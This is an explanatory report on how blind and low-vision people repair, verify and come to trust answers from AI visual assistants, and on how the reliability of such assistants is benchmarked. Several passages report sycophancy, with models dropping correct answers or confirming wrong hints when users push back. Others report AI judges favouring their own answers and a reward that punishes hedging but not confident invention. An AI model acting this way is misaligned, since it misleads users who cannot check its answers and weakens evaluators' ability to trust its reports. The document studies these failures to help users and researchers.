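Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people do next. Their 11 participants, four totally blind and seven legally blind, first learned ways to steer Be My AI in a lab session, practicing on five tasks such as finding an exit door and checking nutrition facts. They then kept diaries of their use of the app in daily life for ten days and discussed selected conversations in a final interview. The study collected 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

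The researchers sorted the diary conversations into three groups according to the number of rounds and whether the user reported success.

| Pattern | Conversations | Median rounds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 286 (79%) | 2 | 1–7 |
| Early failure | 53 (15%) | 3 | 1–9 |
| Long effort, mixed results | 24 (7%) | 10.5 | 8–21 |

In a typical short success, a woman took a photo through an airplane window and the app described the view, which was all she wanted. The early failures came from about half of the participants. They rarely tried to steer the app and often stopped after a few rounds, typically because the camera had missed what they needed.

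In the long conversations, people tried harder to steer the app, and encouraging replies often kept them going. The woman looking for ranch dressing succeeded after ten rounds, but others gave up after a long effort. An encouraging tone is poor evidence of progress, so a user may do better to consider whether the last few rounds have produced any new information.

The 79 percent measures how often users believed they had what they needed, not how often the assistant was right, so a wrong oven setting that nobody noticed would count as a success. The shares are also a poor measure of how often recovery works, because many of the short conversations had no error.

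### Ways to repair an answer

When the first photo lacks the answer, the obvious remedy is to retake it, which worked in about two-thirds of such diary conversations. Retaking the photo helps less when the model misreads clear text.

A narrower question helps when the photo contains the answer but the description leaves it out. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a cook sent Be My AI a picture of eggs in a frying pan, and the app described three eggs, one with a broken yolk. The cook asked whether there was any shell, and the app located a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk. Another user, who was adjusting a dial, asked what the arrow was pointing at. In the diary study, one woman regularly asked the app to describe a single thing "and nothing else around it".

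Splitting a task into smaller steps can expose gaps in a general answer. One participant looking for a box of food asked which shelf it was on, counting from the top, then its position from left to right, and whether anything stood in front of it. Another, whose app kept skipping parts of a long restaurant menu, suggested that it list the sections first and then let her choose. The partial answers can still share an error, because they all come from the same model and often the same photo. Splitting a task therefore can't guarantee that an answer is completely correct, although the second participant considered it the only way to be sure.

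Users can also tell the app what they are about to do. One woman, for example, said that she would photograph her hand touching a bottle. A man found that the app retained his goal across several photos, so he did not have to repeat it.

Users need some practice to learn these techniques. Participants asked ordinary questions in about three-quarters of their diary interactions, and some found the techniques from the lab unnatural. One woman said she had forgotten about them because when she wants information, she asks for it. So an app that needs special phrasing to recover from its mistakes will fail many of its users.

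### The $699.90 dog bed

The riskiest way to check an answer is to suggest a different one. A participant in the diary study was looking at a dog bed in a supermarket when Be My AI gave the price as $699.90. That seemed absurd, so he asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" and the app agreed.

He was probably right. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues observed that the app gave correct information after challenges like this, but neither they nor the users could tell whether it had checked the image again or just gone along with the challenge.

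When a user challenges an answer, the model may also abandon a correct answer or repeat a wrong one. ChatGPT's live video dropped a correct answer about the scent of a spray bottle when a blind woman suggested a different one. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed a person whose white cane Be My AI had called a hiking pole. It repeated that answer even when asked whether the object was a white cane.

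Tests of newer models show that sycophancy is still a problem. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy about images, two models accepted a wrong hint about the number of players in a picture. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites a test of 17 language models, which gave in more as users repeated their objections, so asking "Are you sure?" several times may make the answers less reliable. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that wrong suggestions lowered every tested model's scores, although it used probability problems without images.

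Making a model less likely to change its answer is only a partial solution. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) tested how models responded when a user disputed their moral judgments about images without giving new evidence. Average sycophancy was 33.5 to 42.9 percent for open models and 7.3 to 16.4 percent for commercial ones. The models that corrected more of their own mistakes also abandoned more correct answers. Judging a moral situation is quite different from reading a price, but a user couldn't correct a misread price either if the assistant never changed its answer.

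Agreement is weak evidence because the app may agree whether the hint is right or wrong:

chance the hint is right after agreement = right hints accepted ÷ all hints accepted

Suppose, using invented figures, that users suggest a price to the app 100 times and are right 80 times. If the app confirms 76 of the 80 correct prices and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, it confirms 88 prices, of which 76 are correct. Its confirmation therefore raises the chance that the user is right only from 80 to 86 percent.

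Now suppose that the users don't reveal their guess, take a new photo and ask, "What price is printed on the tag?" The app gives their price in 64 of the 80 cases where they are right. It does so in only 1 of the 20 where they are wrong, because it would have to arrive at the same wrong price independently. When the two prices match, the users are therefore right in 64 of 65 cases, or 98 percent.

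The neutral question works best in a new conversation. In the old one, the model still receives the text containing "$69.99", so it may repeat that price even if the new question doesn't mention it. A new photo from a slightly different angle also helps, because a reflection that hid the decimal point in the first may have moved. Asking the app to read the digits one by one and say where the decimal point is could also reveal the mistake.

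If the new reading doesn't match, the price is still uncertain. In the example, this happens 35 times, and the user is right in 16 of those cases. The man in the supermarket could then ask an employee or have the tag scanned. Those checks would also catch an error that the app repeats in every photo.

### Handing over to a person

Be My Eyes and Aira both let users turn to a human when the AI fails, but they hand over differently.

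| Service | What the person gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes app | A live video call in which the user explains the problem | Free, with no limit on calls |
| Be My Eyes on Meta's glasses | The same kind of call, started by voice | English only, in supported countries |
| Aira Verify | The AI's answer about a photo, to review | Optional addition to Access AI, Aira's free image chat |
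| Aira's live AI sessions | The session itself, which an interpreter monitors | Offered with an invitation to join a testers' waitlist |

Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* recommends calling a volunteer whenever the AI can't answer. The call can connect instantly or take several seconds or more, because the app notifies a batch of volunteers and tries another batch if nobody picks up, according to the company's *Calling a volunteer FAQ*. Its *Call a sighted volunteer* page tells users not to worry about disturbing anyone, since volunteers answer only when they are free. On Meta's AI glasses, the user says "Hey Meta, Be My Eyes", which leaves both hands free to hold a package. Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* gives a language limit for the feature.

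Aira has offered human checks of AI answers since it launched a test version of Access AI in April 2024, according to Aira (2024). Its current app listing describes Aira Verify as a way to have an interpreter confirm a description. Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* promises that a human interpreter will monitor every live AI session. This could catch errors that the user has no reason to suspect, whereas the other services provide a check only when the user asks.

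Xie and colleagues propose adding a handover similar to Aira Verify to Be My AI, so that a user who doubts a description can send it to a human helper along with the photo. They expect this to be quicker than asking for a new description, because the helper only has to check the existing one. They did not test the design, so it isn't clear how much time it would save.

Getting help from a person means giving up some privacy, which some users would rather not do. Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* mentions a woman who prefers the AI when her kitchen is messy, so that no stranger sees it. If the AI handed her over to a human helper, a stranger would see the kitchen.

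Human helpers also make mistakes. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model Assistance for People with Visual Impairments* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who asked a volunteer about the color of a tie. The volunteer was colorblind, didn't mention it, and gave the wrong color. A helper who hears the AI's answer first may be inclined to confirm it, so for a price or a dose, it is safer to ask the helper to read the label before mentioning what the app said.

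## How users come to trust an assistant, and what makes that trust accurate

Users don't have time to check every answer, so they decide which ones to check partly by how much they trust the assistant. That trust can be too high or too low.

### Too much trust and too little

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
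|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Caught error |

Someone who doubts a correct bus number and lets the bus go is under-relying on the assistant. Someone who boards the wrong bus because of a misread number is over-relying on it. Each mistake has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

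under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

When 12 blind people checked an app's names for packaged products at home, the over-reliance rate was about 50 percent and the under-reliance rate was below 5 percent. Nearly all their mistakes were accepting a wrong name. Alharbi and colleagues cite earlier research that links errors blind people can't detect to both overtrust and abandonment of the tool.

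An average trust score can't show either rate. Suppose an assistant gets 75 of 100 answers right, and three users each accept 75 of the 100.

| How the user chooses | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 75 | 0 |
| Accepts three answers in four at random | 56 | 19 |
| Doubts only right answers | 50 | 25 |

All three might give the assistant the same trust rating, although the first would never act on an error and the third would act on every one. The average rating of 3.76 out of 5 in the two-week diary study therefore measures how much people trusted GPT-4o, but not whether they trusted the right answers. Similarly, a remedy that lowers average trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because users may be rejecting more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

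### The skateboarder in the campaign photo

Blind people's trust in AI descriptions was a problem well before chatbots. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants to expect such errors, and many captions included a disclaimer.

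In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong those who thought their best days were behind them. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the software's caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a note that confidence was low. One woman made the caption fit by imagining an older man on the skateboard. In another tweet, the writer asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people and included a picture of two copies of the statue of David. The caption described a person with a tennis racquet, so one participant supposed the person was a gay tennis player. A third participant accepted that the racquet might be a badminton paddle or a beach ball, but still greatly underestimated how wrong the caption was.

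The trust people reported didn't match what they did. The woman who imagined the older skateboarder rated her trust in the captions at only 50 percent and said she had her daughter check photos before she shared them. But she said she would probably have shared the Clinton photo, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

The researchers then tested whether different wording would help. They gave 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users ten captioned tweets each. Some heard captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others heard captions that stressed the chance of error, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". Two further groups got similar wording without numbers.

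Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5, with no significant difference between the groups, but the wording affected which captions people believed. When captions didn't fit the tweet, people who had heard about the chance of error rated their trust in them at an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 in the other group. They also found these captions less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). They found captions that did fit the tweet slightly more helpful than the other group did (4.0 against 3.8).

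The differences are small, and a caption that fits a tweet isn't necessarily true. One tweet asking for wildlife photos had a caption about a swimming bear, which fit the tweet, but the animals were otters. The error wording may have made people rely more on mistakes like that one. Some of the paired phrases differed in more than emphasis. For a caption with a confidence score of 5 percent, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and another heard the more accurate "I have absolutely no idea". Still, whether the captions used numbers or words made no significant difference.

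### What raises and lowers trust now

Current assistants write longer and far more accurate descriptions than earlier ones, and people now trust them more for some tasks than for others. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who use tools such as Be My AI and ChatGPT. One would double-check anything about medicine but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. It is sensible to decide what to check by how much a mistake would matter, although high stakes don't in themselves make an answer less likely to be right.

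Trust also depends on the kind of question. In the ten-day study of Be My AI by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants trusted clear descriptions highly, had little trust in answers about where things were when participants were short of time, and had very little trust in readings of medication labels. This roughly matches the measured error rates, since models do worse on small print and positions than on general descriptions. Frequent users can evidently learn some of an assistant's weak points.

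Users also trust assistants for reasons that have less to do with accuracy. In *From Practice to Perception*, Das summarizes interviews with 19 blind screen reader users and observations of how they used AI tools. Some trusted the tools "99%" of the time, partly because the answers were detailed enough. These users checked answers only when they concerned money, health or work, or when something seemed "fishy". But detail is poor evidence of accuracy, because every added detail is another thing that could be wrong. In one of Das's examples, Be My AI described a man with a guide dog, including the dog's breed, the color of its collar and which hand held the leash. When a participant questioned the breed, the app reaffirmed it. When he asked it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, its answer was no longer certain.

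An assistant may seem less reliable when it expresses doubt about a detail than when it leaves the doubt out. When Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind people to point out unreliable claims in single descriptions, 5 of the 24 objections were to tentative language. One woman wondered why a description used "appears to be" for a baseball card but then named the team outright. MacLeod and colleagues wanted people to become more skeptical of doubtful captions, but a company that wants its product to seem reliable has a reason to avoid cautious wording.

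People's ideas of how the tools work also affect their trust. Some of the people Das interviewed thought of a chatbot as a search through a vast database. One of them, who called it "the king of knowledge", assumed that if ChatGPT didn't have an answer, there was none to find. Participants who described it more accurately, as a program that strings likely words together, had programmed or worked in technology. But MacLeod and colleagues found that neither education nor technical skill predicted trust in captions, so understanding the technology may not keep people from believing a particular wrong answer.

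Researchers have studied first impressions less. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said he could feel the shape of a bottle, so he would be biased against a model that called a square bottle rounded. This is a reasonable first test, but a model can get the shape right and still misread the dose. First impressions also go out of date, and a user who gives up on an assistant early won't find out if it improves. Another participant remembered Be My AI as "really bad at numbers in the beginning" and thought it had since become much better.

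Experiencing an assistant's errors can lower users' trust without making them better at recognizing those errors. In the product-naming experiment in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, participants were less certain in the second round, mainly because the app had been inconsistent about similar products. They also decided faster, but they didn't catch a larger share of the errors than in the first round.

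### When users blame the photo

Even when people notice an error, they may not blame the assistant. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed blamed failures on poor lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance, saying "garbage in, garbage out." The researchers call this self-blame bias. Several of the people Das spoke to also blamed their photos or the wording of their questions. One said "It's my fault," explaining that a bad response meant a bad prompt. Another thought Be My AI had confused a man's left and right hands because the image hadn't uploaded properly, although models often make this mistake with intact images.

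Self-blame keeps trust high because it removes errors from the assistant's record. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 25 are wrong. The user notices 12 of the errors and blames the photo for 8 of those. That leaves 4 errors to blame on the assistant, so the user may think it is right 96 percent of the time, when the true figure is 75 percent. Undetected errors account for 13 points of the gap and self-blame for the other 8. (The figures are again invented.)

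Users who blame their photos for wrong answers are often partly right, though they usually can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the error. The cause matters when they choose what to do next, but much less when they decide how far to trust the next answer, because they will probably take the next photo in much the same way. If one in four answers about a person's own photos is wrong, that person should expect about the same error rate in future answers, whatever the cause.

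Sakib and colleagues propose that assistants point out problems with the photo, so that users can tell whether an error came from the photo or the model. For example, if an app reported that the photo was sharp and showed the whole label, a wrong reading would probably be the model's fault. They have not tested this, and their evidence comes from only six people, most of them recruited through one organization. An app could also lead users to blame themselves even more if it attributed every error to the photo.

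### Showing where descriptions disagree

Chen and colleagues' remedy, software that combines nine descriptions of an image, doesn't require a model to report its own confidence. The software uses another model to split the descriptions into single facts, group the facts about the same thing and join conflicting ones with "or". A coffee table might be described as having a top of "marble or glass or wood". The software also briefly summarizes what the models agreed on, where they disagreed and which details only one of them mentioned.

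Participants found far more false claims with the combined version than with single descriptions, and differences between descriptions prompted nearly all their objections. The number of false claims they found rose from 4 to 29 for images that are difficult for models, such as maps and charts, and from 3 to 27 for poor photos.

The drawback is that users have more to listen to. Thirteen of the 15 participants thought a plain list of nine descriptions was too much, because a screen reader reads them one after another and the listener has to remember the earlier ones. Eleven liked the short summary best. Some found even the combined description overwhelming. The software also has to generate nine descriptions and then merge them, and the merging model could introduce errors. Chen and colleagues expect that live video would leave hardly any time to read out the differences.

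Disagreement between models can also make people doubt something true. One woman flagged Romania on an ancestry map because only some of the models had mentioned it, but the claim was correct. The map contained so much information that each description covered a different part.

The study provides less evidence on whether trust became more accurate. Participants rated the combined descriptions as much less reliable than the single ones. The lower ratings were probably deserved, since the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. Participants gave the single descriptions, which were fluent despite the difficult images, an average of 5.78 out of 7, compared with the 4.56 they had given AI descriptions in general before the test. The woman in the 2017 study similarly doubted captions in general but believed the one about the skateboarder. Because the researchers tested no easy images,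 the results can't show whether the tool would also make people doubt descriptions that deserve their trust.

Users also have to interpret the agreement figures correctly. The software can label the marble top "56%", which means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, not that the top has a 56 percent chance of being marble. One participant felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed, but how secure she should feel depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

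### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose two apps are each wrong 25 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over four possible wrong answers. Both are right 56.25 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). They give the same wrong answer only 1.56 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × ¼). The chance that an answer is wrong when they agree is therefore:

1.56 ÷ (56.25 + 1.56) = 2.7 percent

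Accepting only answers that two apps agree on would cut the error rate from 25 to about 3 percent, but the apps would disagree 42 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks when there are fewer possible wrong answers, and it disappears when both apps run on the same model and make the same errors.

| How the two apps err | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with four possible wrong answers | 58% | 3% |
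| Independently, on a yes-or-no question | 63% | 10% |
| Identically on half the questions, independently on the rest (four possible wrong answers) | 79% | 17% |
| Identically on every question | 100% | 25% |

Users may not know when they are checking an answer with the same model that gave it. Be My AI ran on GPT-4o in 2025, so someone who checked its answers against another app built on GPT-4o was asking the same model twice. Some of Das's interviewees checked answers by repeating the question in a new chat, which also asks the same model again. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues took three or four photos from different angles and believed the answer if the app said "bottle" three times.

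Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, tested how consistently models answer the same question. They photographed rooms with one to six chairs and asked each model 100 times per picture to count the chairs. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the share of correct counts for five of the eight pictures.

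| Picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chairs | 100% | 0% (always counted two) | 7% |
| Three chairs, arranged differently | 77% | 100% | 14% |
| Four chairs | 98% | 100% | 45% |
| Five chairs | 82% | 0% (always counted four) | 36% |
| Six chairs | 92% | 100% | 25% |

Repeating a question can reveal random errors but not systematic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same wrong count for the five chairs all 100 times, even on a setting that allows its answers to vary, so a user who kept asking would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Gemini's counts of the six chairs varied widely, so a few repetitions would have exposed the problem.

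Taking a new photo is a better check than repeating the question. Claude always miscounted the three chairs in one arrangement and always counted them correctly in the other, so a different picture can expose a systematic error. But the same answer from three photos is weaker evidence than the same answer from three independent witnesses, because the same model interprets every photo.

Models from different companies can also make the same error. In another part of the test, Li and colleagues told the models that a seat didn't count as vacant if someone's belongings were on it or on its table, then asked whether a picture showed a vacant seat. One picture showed a backpack hanging off a chair and a laptop nearby. GPT-4o was right 7 times in 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were never right, and the other three models were each right at most 18 times in 100. Most of the six would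 probably have told a blind person that the taken seat was vacant. This is only one picture, and newer models would probably do better on it, but it shows that a second app may repeat the first one's error.

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when the second can't fail in the same way as the first. Another of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees scans the barcode on a can first. If the scan returns "Beans", the interviewee checks whether the AI also describes the can as beans. A barcode reader looks up a number without interpreting the label, so glare over the brand name is unlikely to cause errors in both. This method works for groceries, but it can't confirm that a seat is empty because seats don't have barcodes.

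### Checking a claim by hand

Touch could provide another independent check if users could feel where things are in a picture or on a map. The touchscreen app ImageExplorer lets users move a finger across a picture to hear what is where, then open a second layer to explore the parts of an object. According to the University of Michigan, sound cues guide users, and the app reports their progress so that they don't miss anything. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) cites the original study of the app as showing that exploring images this way made blind participants more skeptical of AI errors than captions did.

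Exploring an image by touch can reveal errors that a fluent caption hides. If a caption mentions a man on a skateboard and the user finds a stage and a crowd but no skateboard, the caption is hard to believe. But the labels under the finger also come from recognition software, so the same mistake can appear in both places and make the caption seem correct. The university's claim that the app allows "independent verification" is therefore too strong. Exploring by touch also takes time. *ImageAssist* (2023), which presents three tools for making it easier, notes that such systems give users a strong sense of control but take a lot of effort.

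A map can be a better basis for checking by touch because its layout comes from geographic data, not an AI model's interpretation of a picture. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes TouchingSpace, which turns a laptop's trackpad into a map of the area within 400 meters of a chosen place. Each point on the trackpad corresponds to a fixed point on the map. A hum grows louder as the user's finger nears a building. When the finger crosses the building's edge, the trackpad vibrates and the laptop speaks the building's name. The user can hold down a key at any time to ask an AI model about the place under their finger.

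Fourteen blind and low-vision people each explored a place they had chosen or were interested in. Eight checked spoken answers with a finger, and ten asked the model about something they had found by touch. When one woman heard that a market was to the east, she moved her finger east until the pad named it. Another participant felt the gap between two buildings, judged it to be about a block, and asked for the distance in feet.

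Users couldn't always check the AI's answers by touch. The AI told one woman that four places she had missed were to the northwest. She moved her finger over one of them without counting it, and afterward she couldn't say whether she or the AI was at fault. Another woman misunderstood a correct direction and rejected it because she had walked there many times, a case of under-reliance.

Catching an error didn't necessarily reduce trust in the assistant as a whole. One man had been to a store that the model described as online only. He believed his own memory but kept trusting the system, since Google Maps and Siri also make mistakes. Another participant said he hadn't considered whether he trusted it. The study had no comparison group or count of how many wrong answers people accepted, so it can't show how much the touchable map improved their judgment.

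Touch also helps most where the model is already reliable. Before the study, Liu and colleagues tested the model on 393 questions about three of the maps, and 83 percent of its answers matched the map data. It was right at least 95 percent of the time about the direction and distance of places from the finger, and 98 percent of the time about whether a place was on the map at all, so it must have done worse on the other questions. An answer that matches the map data can still be wrong, because the map may have a building in the wrong place.

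The map didn't show what went on inside the buildings, such as what a restaurant served or when it closed. Thirteen of the 14 participants asked questions like these. One man heard the model describe a dish as vegan and objected that béchamel, a sauce made with milk, isn't. He had eaten at the restaurant, but someone planning a first visit could not have found the mistake by touching the map.

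## How reliability is measured, and what the measures miss

An assistant's score depends on what a study counts as success, because a blind person can be satisfied with a wrong answer or find a door despite bad directions. Researchers mainly use five methods to measure reliability.

| Method | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching crowd answers | The answer matches what sighted people wrote about the photo | Correct answers in different words |
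| Researchers' coding of real use | Researchers who can see the photo judge the answer correct | Whether the user could do anything with it |
| Users' ratings | The user is satisfied or finds the answer helpful | Errors the user didn't notice |
| Task completion | The user finds the door or the right can | Wrong answers that the user worked around |
| AI judge | A second model approves the answer | Errors that the second model overlooks |

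### Matching the crowd's answers

The standard score for VizWiz questions uses the first method. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, had ten crowd workers look at each photo and answer the blind person's question in a brief phrase. An answer's score depends on how many of the ten gave it:

accuracy = number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, up to a maximum of 1

The University of Colorado's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog* includes a question about which side of the room the toilet is on. Seven people wrote "right", and one each wrote "right side", "left" and "center".

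| Assistant's answer | People who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "right" | 7 | 1 |
| "right side" | 1 | 0.33 |
| "left" | 1 | 0.33 |
| "on the right" | 0 | 0 |

The answer "left" would send the user to the wrong side of the room, but it scores the same as "right side" and higher than "on the right".

People also lose points this way. When Gurari and colleagues scored each worker's answer against the other nine, the average score was only 0.75. In the toilet example, the seven people who wrote "right" would get 1 and the other three 0, for an average of 0.70. So a model that scores 75 percent on VizWiz is not necessarily wrong a quarter of the time.

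The average can also hide what a model is good at. One early model scored 0.47 overall, but 0.81 on unanswerable questions and only 0.26 on the largest category, which included requests to read text or describe clothes. About 60 percent of its total score came from recognizing unanswerable questions.

Current assistants reply in sentences, which makes matching even harder. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, collected long answers to 600 VizWiz questions from professional describers and six models. On ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, Gemini's short answers scored 0.19, the describers' answers 0.06 and GPT-4V's 0.04. When GPT-4 compared the meaning, the order reversed, with GPT-4V at 0.76, the describers at 0.71 and Gemini at 0.63. Of the four measures tested, only GPT-4's scores agreed even moderately with human ratings,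 though GPT-4 may have favored answers from GPT-4V, a closely related model.

The crowd's labels are uncertain. The describers, who spent about four minutes on each question, answered 99 of the 230 that the crowd had called unanswerable. They also failed to answer 61 of the 370 that the crowd had called answerable, sometimes because they didn't recognize a product. GPT-4V abstained on 82 percent of the questions that the crowd had called unanswerable, and the describers abstained on only 57 percent. The describers may have abstained less often simply because they were better at making out blurry photos.

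VizWiz is missing some of the most important questions. Before publishing the collection, Gurari and colleagues removed about 31 percent of the candidate entries, roughly half because they contained no question and the rest mostly to protect people's privacy. They filtered out prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, so a good VizWiz score is weak evidence that an assistant can read a medicine label.

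Automatic scoring rules can also reward the wrong behavior. Choudhary and colleagues trained their small phone model with a reward that includes a component labeled "Hallucination". That component penalizes only hedging, so a description that confidently invented a staircase would lose no points on it.

### What blind and sighted raters can judge

Researchers who code real conversations can accept a correct answer in any wording, but they have to agree on what a good answer is. For *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), three researchers separately compared pairs of descriptions for 30 of 92 photos, then met to settle their criteria, and two of them did the rest. They mainly asked whether each description answered the blind user's question. If neither did, they looked for other merits, such as an explanation of what was wrong with the photo. These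 criteria are sensible, but a user might have preferred a different description.

Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and human describers. Sighted raters who could see the photos gave Gemini significantly lower marks for correctness and helpfulness, because its answers contained false information. Blind and low-vision raters found the answers from all three highly plausible, rating them 0.84 out of 1 on average.

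The two results aren't directly comparable, because people with the photo rated whether an answer was correct and people without it rated how likely it was to be correct. It is fairer to compare blind raters with sighted raters who didn't have the photo either. Huh and colleagues found these sighted raters a poor substitute for blind raters, who tended to find incorrect answers more plausible and extra details less relevant.

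Like users in other studies, blind raters said in interviews that they trusted an answer more when it was detailed and less when it expressed uncertainty. GPT-4V and the describers lost some trust because they often mentioned that a photo was blurry, while Gemini, which gave short answers, kept it. A company that tuned its assistant only on blind users' trust ratings could therefore end up removing useful warnings.

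Sighted raters can check whether a label says 100 mg or 200 mg, but they can't easily tell whether "beside the red folder" would help someone find a mug by touch. Blind raters are better judges of whether an answer is usable. For instance, they objected when GPT-4V described a shirt's surroundings although the question was about its color. A good test should have sighted people check the facts against the photo and blind people judge whether they could act on the answer.

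### Training a model to score like a person

Blind raters are hard to recruit in large numbers. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, tried to get around this by having a few blind people set the criteria and many sighted people apply them. The resulting dataset, VL-GuideData, contains photos, requests such as "Enter the market", answers from models, and scores.

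Eight blind and low-vision people took part, six in the first round and four in the second, with two in both. In the first round they rated descriptions for fear, sufficiency, conciseness, overall quality and whether they could act on them. They wanted a brief overview followed by specific directions and distances, and disliked general warnings to watch out for cars, but they disagreed about how much detail to include. Seven of the eight were men and seven were between 48 and 55, so another panel might have had different preferences.

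Next, 25 sighted people scored about 2,100 answers. They couldn't report a blind person's fear or ability to follow directions, so the researchers replaced those criteria with ones that can be judged from a photo. The sighted raters scored the accuracy of directions and distances instead of whether the user could act on an answer, and safety and the absence of hallucinations instead of fear.

Using sighted raters made it possible to score far more answers and to catch errors that blind raters couldn't see. But an accurate description of a busy junction can still frighten the user, and a correct distance in meters can be hard to use. People also estimate distances poorly from pictures, so the raters' scores for distance are much less certain than their scores for left and right.

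The rating scale is also lenient. An answer with one wrong direction gets 4 out of 5, even if that direction leads into the road. One of the paper's examples of a safer, better structured answer tells the user to "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although ten o'clock is on the left. A sighted rater could easily miss the contradiction in a neat list of steps, but a blind person following the steps would have to stop and guess which way to turn.

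The researchers then built VL-Guide-S, a vision-language model that produces scores instead of text. They trained it first on people's ratings of ordinary images and captions, then on about 1,570 navigation answers scored by GPT-4o mini, which had also written most of the requests and polished the answers. They used the sighted raters' scores to test VL-Guide-S, not to train it.

VL-Guide-S is fast, taking 4 to 11 hours to score answers on several criteria, compared with 51 days for an earlier evaluator. It is less clear how well such tools reflect blind people's opinions. Kim and colleagues compared the rankings from several automatic measures with the blind participants' ratings, on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measures scored between –5 and 10, although most reached 50 or more on a set of ordinary captions. The best was a small early version of the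 team's evaluator, at 10.3. Ignoring ties, it put about 55 of every 100 pairs of answers in the same order as the blind participants, compared with 50 for guessing.

A tool like this could help developers find wrong directions in thousands of answers before blind people test the rest. It can't replace those tests, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on navigation is still limited.

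### How well AI judges find errors

Many researchers use a general-purpose model to grade answers instead of training one for the task. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how reliable such judges are. Its benchmark divides an assistant's failures into twelve types.

| Area | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; important information left out |
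| Reasoning | Missing or misordered steps; a guess presented as fact; self-contradiction |
| Action | Unsafe advice; advice too vague to follow; a definite answer when the assistant should ask for a better view |
| Interaction | Needless length; an answer that is cut off |

The researchers started with correct answers about videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert one or two failures into each answer, for example by leaving out an obstacle or calling a blocked path safe. Seven models then had to identify the failures, with up to two guesses per answer.

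GPT-5.4 did best, but it named the failure in only 52.6 percent of answers that contained one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 45.9 percent and the best open model in 24.6 percent. Picking two of the twelve failure types at random would be right about 17 percent of the time. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 found both in 20.6 percent of cases and at least one in 78.9 percent.

These figures may overstate how many errors GPT-5.4 overlooked, because a judge might recognize that an answer is dangerous but classify the problem as a wrong position instead of unsafe advice. A simpler test gave the judges the correct answer and the altered one and asked which was better. Even then, GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer in both possible orders only 65.4 percent of the time.

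Zhao and colleagues didn't give people the same task, so it is unclear how much better people would do. Two of the researchers checked 200 altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8 percent of them. But they had been told which failure to look for, and confirming a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one.

Even the two commercial models, when used as judges, had particular trouble spotting omitted information, self-contradictions, and definite answers about unclear scenes. Blind users can notice a contradiction without seeing the picture, but they will often miss an omission or an unjustified answer. AI judges are therefore weak on some of the errors that users most need outside help to catch.

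AI models used as judges also favor their own answers. GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2 percent of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 73.3 percent. Some of those answers may have been better than the reference, so the figures probably overstate the bias. Still, they are a good reason not to let a model grade a test it is also taking, as GPT-5 did in one live-video benchmark.

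Giving the judge object detection, depth estimates and a fixed sequence of checks helped a little, raising GPT-5.4's success on single failures by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the type of video. Two blind or low-vision people then compared 40 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair revised using the improved judge and the other using the original. They preferred the improved judge's version 27 times and the original's 7 times. They rated how clear, helpful and safe the answers seemed, without checking them against the video, so a plausible but wrong answer could still have won.

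### What one accuracy figure hides

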